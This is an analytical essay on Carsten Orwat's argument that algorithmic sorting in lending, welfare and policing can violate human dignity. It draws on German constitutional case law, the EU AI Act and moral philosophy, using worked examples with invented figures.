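# Carsten Orwat on algorithmic discrimination and human dignity

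## What Orwat argues and where equality law falls short

Algorithmic discrimination is unjustified unequal treatment that arises when organisations use software to decide, or help decide, who gets a loan, a job, a flat or a welfare payment. Lawyers usually treat it as a problem of equality, asking whether one group fared worse than another without good reason. In *Algorithmic Discrimination From the Perspective of Human Dignity* (2024), Carsten Orwat argues that sorting people by algorithm can violate their dignity even when the sorting is accurate and lawful under equality law.

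Orwat is a senior researcher at the Institute for Technology Assessment and Systems Analysis (ITAS), part of the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology in Germany. Technology assessment studies how a technology affects society, and usually considers how lawmakers might respond. He has worked on such projects since 2000. In 2018 he led a one-year project for Germany's Federal Anti-Discrimination Agency. ITAS's *Risks of discrimination by algorithms* describes the project as a collection and analysis of known cases. The resulting study was published in German in 2019 and in English in August 2020, as *Risks of Discrimination through the Use of Algorithms*. It covers 47 numbered cases, from job platforms to predictive policing, and much of the later article builds on it.

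Orwat submitted the article to *Social Inclusion* on 8 May 2023, and the journal published it on 13 May 2024. His German chapter, *Algorithmische Differenzierung und Diskriminierung aus Sicht der Menschenwürde*, came out the same year in *Künstliche Intelligenz und ethische Verantwortung*, edited by Reder and Koska (2024). The two texts share their structure and most of their argument, but only the chapter includes a short comparison with human decision-makers.

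### The claim and its six factors

The thesis is conditional. Orwat calls generalisation, which means applying to an individual what holds on average for a category, ethically problematic in itself. He does not say that every generalisation violates dignity. For that he looks to six factors, any of which "can" lead to a violation or restriction of dignity:

- (a) A decider treats people unequally on the basis of generalisations that have no comprehensible link to the goal, rest on morally dubious connections or lack a rational justification, and the people concerned cannot contest them.
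- (b) A system with wide reach carries a leftover risk of discrimination, exposes some people to more of it than others, and so treats them as having lesser moral worth.
- (c) The established forms of informed consent stop working, above all where people cannot understand an AI system's criteria or foresee the consequences.
- (d) The law regulates automated decisions inadequately, along with the role of the humans involved and the consent that people give.
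- (e) People lose control over comprehensive profiles of themselves, and with it any say in the picture of their personality that others create.
- (f) The state and private companies grow more dominant over the people they decide about, through technical enforcement of rules, market concentration and AI's capacity to detect dependence and weakness.

Orwat concludes that where these factors operate, alone or in combination, the protection of dignity "can no longer be guaranteed". This is weaker than saying that a violation has occurred, and he says further work must settle exactly when a restriction or violation takes place. He adds that the effects weigh more heavily the more a person needs what is at stake, and his examples include education, employment, health care, housing and asylum.

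Factors (c) and (d) are failures of safeguards, which Orwat calls compensation mechanisms. Consent, explanation or appeal can preserve a person's status as a subject while somebody else decides about them, and so keep the decider from violating the German constitutional ban on making a human being a mere object. Orwat gives this idea more prominence in the German chapter, where he says a violation can occur when problematic factors overlap and the established safeguards are less and less able to compensate for them.

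### Proxies, bias and fairness metrics

Orwat uses the neutral term algorithmic differentiation for the use of algorithms to sort people in decisions about goods, positions, benefits or burdens. Much of it relies on proxies, which are easily measured traits that stand in for the traits that matter. In his example, an airline wants to know whether a pilot is able to fly an aircraft, but examining each pilot thoroughly takes time and money, so the rule refers to age, which is on file. Economists and lawyers call this statistical discrimination, which means deciding about a person from easily obtained information about a group instead of examining the person.

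The 2020 study describes a less benign case from Belgium, where the equality body was then investigating the energy supplier EDF Luminus. The company refused to supply electricity to people in a certain postcode area because it associated the area with bad payers, so residents who could pay were refused too. Machine learning works on the same principle, but it replaces the single proxy with a model that weights many variables according to patterns in past data.

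Such models can go wrong in several ways, all of which Orwat traces to human choices about data, design and use. The data may record earlier unequal treatment. *Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence* (Zuiderveen Borgesius 2020) describes a British medical school that trained a selection program on its old admissions files in the 1980s. The program disfavoured women and people with an immigrant background, as the staff had. Data may also include too few people from some groups. The same paper reports that Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial face recognition systems and found error rates of 8.1% for male faces and 20.6% for female faces. They thought the usual test sets included too few women and dark-skinned people.

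Developers may also pick a poor target. If they define a "good employee" as one who stays for many years, the program will give lower scores to groups with higher turnover, often women, who may do the job equally well. Organisations also sometimes use a system in a field it wasn't trained for. Deleting gender or ethnicity from the data doesn't solve the problem, because a model can often infer ethnic origin from where a person lives.

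Computer scientists have responded with fairness metrics, which measure unequal treatment so that developers can compare and adjust systems. Some are ratios of error rates. If a bank uses a system to flag likely defaulters, a false positive is a flagged customer who would have repaid, and a false negative is an unflagged customer who defaults. One simple metric is the false positive rate in one group divided by the rate in another. A result of 1 means that customers who would repay are equally likely to be wrongly flagged in both groups.

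The metrics conflict. Suppose, with invented figures, that 500 of 1,000 customers in one group would default and 200 of 1,000 in another, and that the system catches 80% of defaulters and wrongly flags 20% of good payers in both. The error rates are equal, but the flags are not equally reliable. In the first group the system flags 400 defaulters and 100 good payers, so 80% of flags are correct. In the second it flags 160 of each, so only 50% are correct. Making the flags equally reliable would mean giving up the equal error rates. The legal scholar Antje von Ungern-Sternberg (2022) concludes in *Discriminatory AI and the Law* that designers influence how errors fall on different groups, and that regulators could shape that choice through legal rules. She considers it a normative question which error rates are acceptable for a refused loan or a place on a no-fly list.

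In the 2020 study, Orwat also argues that fairness metrics don't measure whether a system should be used in the first place. Even if a bank balanced its errors perfectly between groups, whether it should score people this way would still be an open question.

### What equality law asks of a claimant

Equality law restricts unequal treatment based on protected characteristics such as gender, ethnicity, religion, disability and age. Under Germany's General Equal Treatment Act, direct discrimination means treating one person less favourably than another in a comparable situation because of such a characteristic. Indirect discrimination means applying an apparently neutral rule that puts people with the characteristic at a particular disadvantage, unless a legitimate aim justifies the rule and the means are appropriate and necessary. For example, an employer discriminates directly by excluding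 applicants of a certain ethnic origin, and may discriminate indirectly by marking down part-time work, because women work part-time more often than men.

The prohibition of indirect discrimination applies even without bad intent, as Zuiderveen Borgesius stresses, so the law does cover proxies. Von Ungern-Sternberg expects this prohibition to become more important, because a developer can easily keep gender out of a program and still disadvantage women through variables that correlate with it.

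Orwat argues that the German Act makes it hard for people to start a case over algorithmic discrimination. The claimant must first prove that they were treated differently from other people and that they differ from them in a protected characteristic. They must then produce evidence making it substantially probable that the characteristic was the cause. Only then does the burden of proof shift to the accused party. Someone who is ignored in a shop while the staff serve everyone else can manage this, but someone who receives a personalised offer on a screen has nobody to compare themselves with, and the offer may change by the hour.

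Zuiderveen Borgesius gives the example of a bank that refuses a loan through its website. The customer does not learn why and cannot see whether the system turns down a disproportionate share of women. The bank may not know either. Von Ungern-Sternberg adds that someone refused a loan can hardly prove that they would have repaid it. Legal costs also deter people, as does dependence on the other side, for instance when the claimant still hopes to get the job.

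The 2020 study shows that researchers can often prove unequal treatment without examining the software, by sending in test users or collecting outcomes on a large scale. It also cites Jon Kleinberg and colleagues, who argue that algorithms are easier to check than people because an investigator with access can vary the inputs and watch what changes. But an ordinary applicant has neither the access nor the statistics, and outside testing fails where decisions leave no public trace, as in closed administrative procedures. Orwat therefore recommended collective lawsuits and legal rights of access for equality bodies, the public institutions that support victims of discrimination. If lawmakers adopted both, much of the difficulty of proving discrimination would go away. That difficulty is a defect of enforcement and does not by itself show that anyone's dignity has suffered.

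Equality law would have two limits even if claimants had perfect evidence. It permits indirect disadvantage that has an adequate justification, so a claimant can prove the disadvantage and still lose. It also protects only a limited list of characteristics. AI systems can look for other traits, such as naivety, suggestibility or signs of depression, and Orwat asks in the 2020 study whether the German list needs extending to cover such traits.

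### Residual risk and reach

Developers cannot remove every error by testing and correcting a system. The risk of discrimination that remains is called residual risk, and Orwat asks who decides how much of it people must accept. His main example is the AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, which bans some uses and sets conditions for others it classes as high-risk. He quotes the text that the European Parliament adopted on 13 March 2024. Article 9(5), on risk management, refers to "residual risk", to what is "acceptable" and to reducing risks "as far as technically feasible". Article 15(1) requires an "appropriate level of accuracy".

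Testing costs money, and Orwat reads these terms as allowing providers to weigh avoiding risk against the cost of doing so. The Act also does not settle whether the European Commission, standards bodies, developers, providers, users or certifiers make this judgement. He fears that this will result in a level of discrimination that society did not choose.

The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights, which Orwat cites, holds that one can decide only case by case, not by an abstract threshold, when discrimination is significant enough. If so, legislators could hardly have set a number in a general statute, and the vagueness of "acceptable" is partly unavoidable. Orwat's complaint about who decides is therefore stronger than his complaint about vagueness.

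Neither article applies yet. The think tank FPF's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives the original date as 2 August 2026, but an amending law of July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, these duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and essential services, and from 2 August 2028 to systems embedded in regulated products.

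The delay gives the EU's standardisation committee time to write standards on how to comply. According to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026), these will create a presumption of conformity, meaning that the law presumes a provider who follows them has met its obligations. The standards bodies on Orwat's list therefore stand to gain a large say in practice. However, a standard may prescribe a procedure for judging risk and let the provider set the level, in which case Orwat's question would apply to the provider instead. The Commission will also issue guidelines, but those that FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) lists for Article 9 concern paragraph 10, while the word "acceptable" is in paragraph 5.

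Small error rates matter more when a system is widely used. A system can become widely used because it dominates a market, because many authorities buy it, or because developers build it into many other products. In a hypothetical case, one million people apply for a benefit, 100,000 of them from group B. The system wrongly refuses 3% of applicants in group B and 1% of everyone else, which means 3,000 wrongful refusals in group B and 9,000 outside it. The overall rate of wrongful refusal is 1.2%, which a provider might present as a good result, even though group B makes up 10% of applicants and 25% of those wrongly refused.

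A fair assessment of algorithms has to compare them with human officials. Zuiderveen Borgesius points out that many people discriminate and that algorithms might still do better. In the German chapter, Orwat replies that human discrimination tends to be isolated, whereas one system can cover everybody. He asks whether this wider reach might cancel or even outweigh the gain over biased human deciders, but offers no figures.

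Whether the system makes things worse depends on how common bias was among officials before. If officials decided the 100,000 group B cases in the invented benefit example, a biased official would wrongly refuse 12% and an unbiased one 1%. If one official in ten were biased, officials would wrongly refuse 2.1% on average, or 2,100 cases, so the system would make things worse with its 3,000 wrongful refusals. If one in four were biased, officials would wrongly refuse 3,750, and the system would be an improvement despite its reach.

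Totals don't show whether the same people are refused repeatedly, though. A person turned down by one biased official can try elsewhere. Suppose two lenders each wrongly refuse 3% of applicants from group B. If their errors are independent, about 9 in every 10,000 of those who apply to both will be wrongly refused by both. If the lenders use the same system and the same data, the figure is 300.

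## Human dignity in German constitutional law

Someone rejected by every lender that uses the same system has suffered a serious disadvantage, but it is not obvious that their dignity has been injured. To argue that such treatment can injure dignity, Orwat needs a concept of dignity that a court or regulator could apply. Critics often object that no such concept exists, because dignity is abstract and people interpret it differently. Orwat replies that lawmakers have written dignity into many constitutions and human rights documents, and that judges have since given it content case by case. He relies on Germany's Federal Constitutional Court because he thinks the concept has become largely concrete in its case law.

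Article 1(1) of the Basic Law, the German constitution, makes human dignity inviolable and obliges all state authority to respect and protect it. In Orwat's summary of the case law on this article, dignity is a claim to value and respect that every human being has, whatever their characteristics, achievements or social status. It covers a person's individuality, identity and integrity, as well as elementary legal equality.

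### The object formula and the subject formula

Courts cannot decide cases with a definition this broad. The court's best-known test is the object formula, under which the state must not make a human being a mere object of its action. Orwat takes it from a dispute over the microcensus, a compulsory survey of 1% of the population. A woman in Bavaria refused to answer its 60 questions, and the district office fined her 100 marks. The local court doubted that the state could ask about holidays, including who had travelled, where they went and where they stayed.

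In its order on the microcensus, the Federal Constitutional Court (1969) held that the state would violate dignity if it subjected people to "compulsory registration and cataloguing of their entire personality", even in anonymous statistics. But it upheld the survey's questions about holidays because they concerned conduct in the outside world, not the part of life that is secret by its nature, and because members of a community must tolerate some surveys that the state needs for planning. Orwat draws on the ban on cataloguing when he discusses comprehensive profiles, but does not mention that the Court upheld the survey.

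The word "mere" matters because a tax office assessing a return also treats the taxpayer as an object in some sense, and nobody thinks that this violates dignity. The court therefore refined the test with the subject formula, under which the state must not treat people in a way that fundamentally calls into question their status as subjects by failing to respect the value they have for their own sake. This is close to Kant's ban on using people merely as means.

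For concrete decisions, Orwat adds a test from Wolfram Höfling, a constitutional lawyer who wrote a commentary on Article 1. Höfling starts from relationships of subordination and dependence, in which one side inevitably treats the other as an object to some degree. He asks whether compensation mechanisms still secure the person's status as a subject. Suppose a welfare office uses software to score claimants. The office still treats them as subjects if they learn the reasons and can put their case to an official who can change the result, but this is doubtful if the official only passes on the score.

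Höfling's test suits Orwat's purpose because it turns an abstract value into questions about procedure that an inspector could investigate. However, it is a commentator's proposal, not a ruling of the court, and it doesn't specify how good a safeguard has to be, such as whether a formal right of appeal that hardly anyone uses is enough.

In the preprint *Normative Challenges of Risk Regulation of Artificial Intelligence and Automated Decision-Making*, Orwat, Bareis and colleagues (2022) acknowledged that features for applying dignity to the risks of AI "have not yet been worked out". They listed candidates, including conditions for valid consent, for humiliation and for manipulation, and said that society would have to make normative choices about them. They also warned that rules written for judges, who look back at a single case, are hard to turn into general standards for assessing risks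 in advance. This warning was about data protection and equal treatment statutes, but it seems just as true of constitutional case law.

The reply to the vagueness objection only partly succeeds. The court has made dignity fairly concrete for censuses and wiretaps, but that doesn't mean anyone can apply it to a credit score. Orwat's six factors are meant to close this gap. In the preprint, Orwat and colleagues make the more definite suggestion that legislators should define in advance when a ban on automated decisions takes effect. They consider this particularly relevant where the deployer cannot explain the criteria and their weights, or where the decision concerns something essential to a decent life. A regulator could check either condition without first defining dignity.

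### From dignity to self-definition

Most German law on personal data rests on the general right of personality, which the court derived from human dignity and the right to free development of personality in Article 2(1). The general right protects a person's identity and self-presentation and has several branches.

The most relevant branch here comes from the Federal Constitutional Court's (1983) judgment on a planned census of the whole population. The court recognised a right to informational self-determination, meaning that individuals may in principle decide how their personal data are disclosed and used. It reasoned that people who cannot tell what others know about them cannot plan freely. For example, someone who expects the authorities to record who attended a demonstration may stay at home. Because computers could now combine scattered facts into nearly complete personality profiles,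 the court also no longer regarded any personal data as insignificant.

The court nevertheless found the census questions compatible with dignity, provided that the legislature added safeguards. It struck down the rules that let officials compare census returns with the civil registers and pass individual records to other authorities. The court also warned against reducing the individual to "a mere information object". Orwat uses almost the same expression when he writes that statistical discrimination treats people as information objects. But the court gave this warning as a reason to limit data processing, not to forbid it.

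The legal scholar Gabriele Britz argues that the right of personality must let people take part in the processes that form their personality, so that they can understand it as freely chosen. Susanne Baer, also a legal scholar, sees dignity as a promise to recognise different perceptions of self, all of which deserve equal respect. Orwat concludes from this that bans on discrimination and the right to informational self-determination share the purpose of helping to prevent inappropriate external images, which are pictures of someone's personality that others form and that the person neither chose nor controls. For example, an employer who assumes that a woman of 30 will soon leave to have children treats her worse than a man and also decides for her what kind of life she will lead.

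This gives Orwat an objection that equality law does not provide. A customer who receives a personalised offer can object that a company has assigned them a personality, without having to show that anyone else got a better offer. The objection has limits, because the right gives people a say in their external image but not full control over it. In *Right to be forgotten I* (2019), a decision on online press archives, the Federal Constitutional Court held that other people's free judgement also helps to form a personality, and that nobody can restrict public information about themselves to what fits their self-image.

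Britz and Baer later became judges of the court and sat on both the 2019 case and the 2023 case on police data. The 2019 decision discusses third parties who use data opaquely to attribute characteristics, types or profiles to people. This passage is close to Britz's earlier work. Orwat cites both the scholarship and the decisions, but they are not fully independent support for his view.

### Degradation

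Discrimination violates dignity most directly when it degrades people, that is, when it treats them as having less worth than others. Orwat reports broad agreement among German commentators that some forms of discrimination need no further argument to count as violations of dignity. Höfling names racial discrimination and similarly humiliating treatment. Christian Hillgruber adds discrimination because of a disability, especially where it threatens to exclude people. Matthias Herdegen refers to direct discrimination that interferes with basic freedoms on the grounds listed in Article 3(3) of the Basic Law, which include sex, race, faith and disability. According to Orwat, these characteristics matter so much because they are immutable and make up a person's identity, and because the framers of the Basic Law wanted to break with the crimes of the Nazi regime.

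In 2017 the Federal Constitutional Court declined to ban the far-right National Democratic Party (NPD) because nothing indicated that the party would achieve its aims. According to the court's press release, *No prohibition of the National Democratic Party of Germany* (2017), the party wanted an authoritarian state built on an ethnically defined "people's community", a concept the judges found disrespects human dignity. Orwat cites the judgment for the principle that dignity includes elementary legal equality.

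He then extends the idea to software, arguing that severe and systematic algorithmic discrimination on the grounds in Article 3(3) degrades people, especially when they depend heavily on the decision or are particularly vulnerable, as welfare recipients, refugees and migrants are. The residual risk in a widely used system could then raise a question of human dignity.

This is a large step, because the NPD openly wanted to rank people by descent, whereas a lender whose model makes more mistakes about one ethnic group may have no view about that group. Herdegen also writes about direct discrimination, while much algorithmic discrimination is indirect and works through proxies. Orwat's argument requires that a practice can degrade people through its effects as well as its message. That is plausible when an authority knows that its system wrongly refuses one group far more often and keeps using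 it, because the authority then accepts an error rate for this group that it would presumably not accept for others. It is less plausible when nobody has noticed the error and the authority would correct it at once if it knew.

Orwat mentions two scandals, SyRI and Robodebt, as examples but does not describe them. SyRI was a Dutch system that linked data from several government bodies to flag people who might be committing benefit or tax fraud. The authorities used it in poorer neighbourhoods and did not disclose the risk model. In February 2020 a court in The Hague held that the legislation behind SyRI violated the right to private life, partly because neither the people concerned nor the judges could check how the system worked.

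Robodebt was an Australian scheme that demanded money back from welfare recipients. It took a person's annual income from tax records and spread it evenly over the year's 26 fortnights. Suppose someone earned $2,000 a fortnight for half the year and correctly claimed benefits while out of work for the other half. Averaging gives $1,000 in every fortnight, so the person appears to have hidden income while on benefits. Recipients then had to disprove the debt, often with payslips that were years old. The government conceded in 2019 that it had no legal basis for raising debts in this way, and a royal commission condemned the scheme in 2023.

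These cases support Orwat's argument about dependence. Robodebt in particular shows how an authority can humiliate people by making them prove their innocence against a crude calculation. But neither case is a clear example of discrimination on a ground in Article 3(3). The Dutch court decided on privacy grounds and could not establish whether the model discriminated. The Australian scheme's use of averaging produced false debts regardless of the recipient's sex or origin. Robodebt was also inaccurate, so it cannot show that accurate sorting violates dignity.

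Feedback loops are a better example of structural discrimination. They arise when a system's predictions influence what people record and the system then learns from these records without correction. For example, two districts might have 100 offences a year each, with police recording half of the offences in the district they patrol and a fifth in the other. If past records happen to show slightly more crime in district A, the software sends the patrol there. The next year's records show 50 offences in A and 20 in B, which appears to confirm the prediction, so the patrol stays in A although crime is equal in both districts.

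Orwat argues that loops of this kind make it difficult or impossible for people to escape a classification by their own efforts, and so impair both their self-determination and their equal standing. A resident of district A can behave impeccably and still live in an area marked as dangerous in the data. In the German chapter, Orwat also cites Behrendt and Loh, who argue that loops mainly affect groups that are already disadvantaged, because they tend to disclose more personal data. Developers could break the loop in the policing example by adjusting the records for where officers were on patrol, but otherwise the disadvantage persists even if no one intends it.

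### Restriction or violation

Orwat writes that his factors can lead to a "violation or restriction" of dignity. This wording is a problem in German law, because the state may restrict most fundamental rights with sufficient justification, but not dignity. The Federal Constitutional Court (2004) stated this most clearly in its judgment on police bugging of private homes, where it gave absolute protection to a core of private life and ruled out any trade-off between this core and the prosecution of crime. The court added that surveillance of a home does not necessarily infringe dignity, but found that the existing rules of criminal procedure did not fully satisfy the requirements of dignity. Orwat also concludes from this judgment that near-total surveillance over a long period violates dignity if it can become the basis of a personality profile.

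Unlike human dignity, informational self-determination can be restricted. The census judgment allows the legislature to do this for an overriding public interest if the law is clear and proportionate and provides safeguards. The court followed this approach in the case closest to Orwat's subject, which concerned software that searches and links police data.

The state of Hesse bought Palantir's program Gotham in 2017. By the end of 2022 its police were using it in about 14,000 cases a year, 12,000 of them as a precaution against crime. In *Automated data analysis* (2023), the Federal Constitutional Court held that Hesse's rule on precautionary use was incompatible with the Basic Law and that a similar rule in Hamburg was void. Both rules violated the right to informational self-determination because they allowed very extensive analysis without requiring a sufficiently specific danger. The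 court stated, however, that the police can in principle justify automated analysis.

The more serious the interference, the stronger the justification must be. Under the judgment, looking up a known person in a database is relatively minor, while a machine assessment of how dangerous an individual is counts as particularly serious. A high error rate, a likelihood of discrimination or an algorithm that is difficult to scrutinise makes an interference more serious. For serious interferences the police generally need an identifiable danger to an interest as important as life or liberty, and they may use self-learning systems only with special procedural safeguards. Orwat cites the judgment for its warnings about profiles, discrimination and the loss of state oversight. These warnings are relevant, but the Federal Constitutional Court treated discrimination risk as becoming "less tolerable"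 by degrees, which is the language of balancing. GFF, a civil rights organisation behind the complaints, lists two further cases as pending, on rules in Bavaria and Hesse.

A welfare office must stop using a scoring system that violates dignity, however much money the system saves. If the system only restricts the right of personality, the state can defend it as proportionate, much as a defendant in equality law can justify an indirect disadvantage. Orwat's claim that his argument goes further than equality law is therefore strongest where dignity itself is at stake, but the data-processing decisions he cites rest mostly on the right of personality. In the preprint, Orwat and colleagues raise the same difficulty when they ask what it means for dignity to be inviolable and which specifications follow from that.

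One way to repair the argument is to treat restriction and violation as points on a scale. Scoring people would restrict their right of personality, and the state would have to justify the restriction. The restriction would become more serious as explanation, appeal and human review were removed, until the person no longer counted as a subject and the state violated their dignity. This fits Höfling's test and Orwat's emphasis on safeguards, but somebody would still have to decide when a restriction becomes a violation. An absolute ban also wouldn't settle the comparison with human officials, because an official who refuses people on racial grounds violates their dignity too.

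### Private companies

Many of Orwat's examples involve banks, employers and platforms, but the object formula concerns the state. He relies on the 2019 decision to cover private companies. The complainant in that case had served a prison sentence for murdering two people in 1981. *Der Spiegel* had put its old reports in a free online archive, and they appeared at the top of any search for his name. Germany's highest civil court rejected his claim against the publisher. The Federal Constitutional Court overturned that judgment because it violated his general right of personality, and sent the case back.

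The judges explained that fundamental rights generally do not bind private parties directly. Instead, civil courts must take these rights into account when they interpret private law, and weigh one side's rights against the other's. Relevant factors include how unavoidable the situation is, how unequal the parties are and how important the service is to society. Where a company becomes as dominant as the state, the effect of fundamental rights on it can be "close, or even equal to" their effect on the state. Orwat quotes this passage and the court's observation that people can hardly avoid giving data to companies that provide basic services.

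The passage concerns informational self-determination, which the Federal Constitutional Court said was "not relevant here" because the man objected to published articles and not to opaque use of his data. The court's remarks on this right therefore did not decide the case, but they carry some weight because its headnotes include the right's effect on private parties. Courts can balance this right against others, whereas the ban on violating dignity is absolute, and the right binds dominant companies most strongly. A credit agency whose score nearly every landlord and lender consults might come close to the position of a state, but a medium-sized firm that filters job applications would not, and a court would have to weigh the firm's freedom to choose its staff.

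Article 1(1) itself gives Orwat a firmer basis for constraining private companies, because it obliges the state to protect dignity as well as respect it. In the preprint, Orwat and colleagues treat the protection of fundamental rights as primarily the state's duty, and see that duty as a main justification for regulating risk. A legislature can set rules for a lender's software whether or not the lender dominates its market. But in Europe much of this legislation now comes from the EU, and the German court applies the Basic Law as its main standard only where EU law leaves member states room to make choices. Elsewhere the German formulas can help to interpret European rules, but they do not bind the EU's courts.

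## Judging individuals by group statistics

German constitutional law gives Orwat a ban on treating people as mere objects, but it does not explain why a decision based on group data should count as such treatment. For this, Orwat turns to moral philosophy. He surveys several positions and does not lay out the argument step by step, but one can reconstruct it like this:

1. Human dignity requires deciders to treat people as individuals and with respect. Orwat states this and takes the duty of respect from Kant.
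2. Statistical generalisation decides about a person from data about a group, without examining the person. Orwat states this too, citing Britz.
3. A decider who generalises therefore treats people as information objects and not as individuals. Orwat states this, but calls it controversial when such treatment is morally wrong.
4. Treating someone as an information object means treating them as a mere object, unless safeguards restore their standing. Orwat states only that people need working safeguards against becoming mere objects. The reader has to supply the link between the two kinds of object.
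5. Where the safeguards fail, generalising about people can violate or restrict their dignity. This is Orwat's conditional conclusion.

Orwat calls generalisation ethically problematic in itself because it uses group information much like a stereotype, but he needs something more to show that it violates dignity. A doctor who chooses a dose from trial results also decides about a patient from data about other people, and few patients would feel reduced to an object.

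### Kant and the possibility of consent

Kant's *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785) demands that people treat each other "always at the same time as an end, never merely as a means". A customer uses a plumber as a means to fix a tap, and does nothing wrong as long as the plumber can agree to the job. Kant did not write about statistics, so Orwat needs a test for when using people as a means becomes using them merely as a means. He finds two versions, both based on consent.

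The philosopher Peter Schaber starts from Kant's example of the false promise, in which someone borrows money and promises to repay it while intending not to. The lender cannot possibly consent to this, because they have no reason to and would act irrationally if they did. The philosopher Christine Korsgaard asks whether the other person had a chance to choose the end. Coercion and deception take away this chance, so Korsgaard considers them the most fundamental wrongs that people can do to each other.

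The two versions can give different results for scoring. A lender who scores applicants secretly fails Korsgaard's test, because people cannot choose something they do not know about. A lender who publishes the rule and competes with other lenders probably passes. Schaber's test also requires that the applicant have a reason to accept the rule. Orwat concludes from both that people need information and a chance to influence how others treat them. He also cites Melissa Fahmy, who doubts that consent can make disrespectful treatment permissible, and he thinks this doubt probably applies to serious algorithmic discrimination.

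### A lender's rule

Suppose a lender refuses everyone in a category where more than 15% of earlier borrowers defaulted. Anna applies and falls into a category where 200 of 1,000 did. The score is accurate, in that about 200 of the next 1,000 applicants from this category would default too. But the lender refuses all 1,000, including the roughly 800 who would have repaid.

Orwat stresses that what AI developers call predicting is usually assigning a person to a category, which they have often built from data about other people. Anna, for example, was not among the earlier borrowers, and nobody has examined her and concluded that she will default.

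The lender has a financial reason for the rule. Suppose it lends each person €1,000 for a year at 17.6% interest, and defaulters repay nothing. It roughly breaks even when 15% default. On 1,000 loans in Anna's category, it would earn about €141,000 in interest and lose €200,000 to defaults. Under Schaber's test, Anna might have reason to accept some rule of this kind, because a lender that ignored risk would have to charge her more or stop lending. She has much less reason to accept a rule that gives her no chance to show she is one of the 800 who would repay.

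Deborah Hellman, an American legal scholar, holds that discrimination is wrong when it demeans people, and that whether it demeans them depends on what the distinction means in its social context. One of her examples, which Reinhardt retells in *When is algorithmic discrimination wrong?* (2024), comes from Nelson Mandela's autobiography. Under apartheid, prisoners classed as black had to wear shorts, while others got long trousers. Shorts suited the climate, but they marked grown men as boys. Hellman holds that the practice was demeaning whether or not it harmed the prisoners, and that a practice can demean people even if no one intends it or feels demeaned.

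Eidelson (2013), in *Treating People as Individuals*, bases the duty on respect for autonomy instead. Orwat uses the version in Eidelson's later book, according to which a decider treats someone as an individual if and only if two conditions hold:

- The decider gives appropriate weight to evidence of how the person has exercised autonomy in shaping their life, where this evidence is reasonably available and relevant to the decision.
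- Where the decider's judgements concern the person's choices, they do not disparage the person's capacity to make those choices as an autonomous agent.

Suppose Anna's category is people who have moved house twice in a year. There is no history of contempt for such people, so the lender's refusal probably does not demean her under Hellman's test. But if Anna offered three years of bank statements showing that she always paid her rent, and the lender ignored them, it failed to treat her as an individual under Eidelson's first condition.

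The opposite can also happen. Suppose a lender refuses an applicant based on her district, which banks refused to serve for decades because of its residents' ethnic origin. She has just arrived in the country and has no financial records, so the lender has no evidence of her choices to ignore, and it may make no disparaging judgement about her capacity to choose. Eidelson's conditions could then both hold, but the refusal might still demean her under Hellman's test because it continues a practice that treated residents as worth less.

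Orwat writes that these philosophical approaches reach similar conclusions to the Kantian ones. They agree in many ordinary cases of prejudice but disagree in the cases that matter most to his thesis, where a company accurately sorts people into a category that no law protects. In those cases Orwat needs Eidelson's account more than Hellman's, but Eidelson says explicitly that treating people as individuals does not mean giving up inductive generalisation. Eidelson's account supports the claim that a lender wrongs Anna by ignoring her record, but not the claim that generalising is problematic in itself.

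Reinhardt also combines Hellman with Kant. She argues that every algorithm must make distinctions, and that a distinction is wrong when it is demeaning. She thinks Hellman's test suits software well because software has no intentions and the people affected often don't know that it has sorted them. But she thinks the test doesn't fully explain why demeaning people is wrong, and she finds an explanation in Kant's duty of respect, which forbids denying others the respect they are owed. She doesn't think demeaning someone requires a comparison with others, since the shorts would have been demeaning even if every prisoner had worn them.

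This last point supports Orwat's view that people can object to how they were treated without finding someone who fared better. But Reinhardt does not think generalisation is suspect in itself, and on her account the lender who refuses people because they moved house may do nothing wrong. She also rejects Hellman's view that only someone in a position of power can demean another. Orwat treats dependence and dominance as central, though mainly because they reduce people's control over their own lives.

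### Can anyone avoid generalising?

The American legal scholar Frederick Schauer objects that individual assessment also relies on generalisation. Binns (2017), in *Fairness in Machine Learning*, illustrates this with an employer who believes that smokers work less hard. If the employer tests applicants' productivity instead of asking whether they smoke, it still has to generalise from test scores to behaviour at work, and some people who do badly in the test would have done well in the job.

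The same is true of Anna's lender. Suppose 600 of the 1,000 applicants have clean payment records. Of these, 30 would default, as would 170 of the other 400. A lender who reads the records can accept the 600 and refuse the 400, wrongly refusing 230 people instead of 800. But those 230 can still make the same complaint, and the lender trusts the clean records only because other people with clean records repaid. If Schauer is right, the objection is only to generalising too crudely, and a better model would resolve it.

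Orwat cites Schauer on the danger of spurious correlations but does not answer this objection. Viganò, Hertweck and colleagues (2022) reply to it in *People are not coins*. They concede that all prediction generalises, but distinguish between throwing one coin a thousand times and throwing a thousand coins once. Similarly, an insurer could set a driver's premium from that driver's own accidents, or from the accidents of people of the same age and sex. They consider only using other people's data morally suspect, because it makes the driver answer for what others did.

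This reply shows that Schauer's point does not remove the difference between a person's own record and other people's, but it is of limited use in practice. As Viganò and colleagues acknowledge, most people's histories are too short for a reliable forecast, and nobody takes out enough mortgages to have a personal default rate. Even the lender who reads Anna's bank statements has to judge their significance from other borrowers' records, and so would still be doing what Viganò and colleagues object to. They therefore treat the duty as one that other moral reasons can override. For example, an emergency doctor should use statistics about other patients if this makes the patient more likely to survive.

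In a 2019 passage that Munch and Knudsen quote in *Treating People as Individuals and as Members of Groups*, Clinton Castro, another philosopher, says that people's treatment should depend on the content of their own character, not that of their groups. Rubel, Castro and Pham, in *Algorithms, Agency, and Respect for Persons*, apply concerns about agency and respect to software used in criminal sentencing and teacher evaluation. Castro's principle explains why Anna's rent payments seem a fairer basis than her postcode, but it does not refute Schauer, because a lender can only infer character from conduct by generalising. Eidelson's account handles the objection better because it lets the lender generalise as long as Anna's own choices carry appropriate weight.

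Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen, a Danish philosopher, doubts that a right to be treated as an individual would rule out statistical discrimination. On his definition, which Munch and Knudsen quote, a decider treats someone as an individual if and only if the decider uses all relevant information reasonably available, "statistical or non-statistical". A lender who considered Anna's category, her records and all other such information would meet this standard, even if it refused her. The third step of Orwat's argument would then be false, because a decider could use group data and still treat people as individuals.

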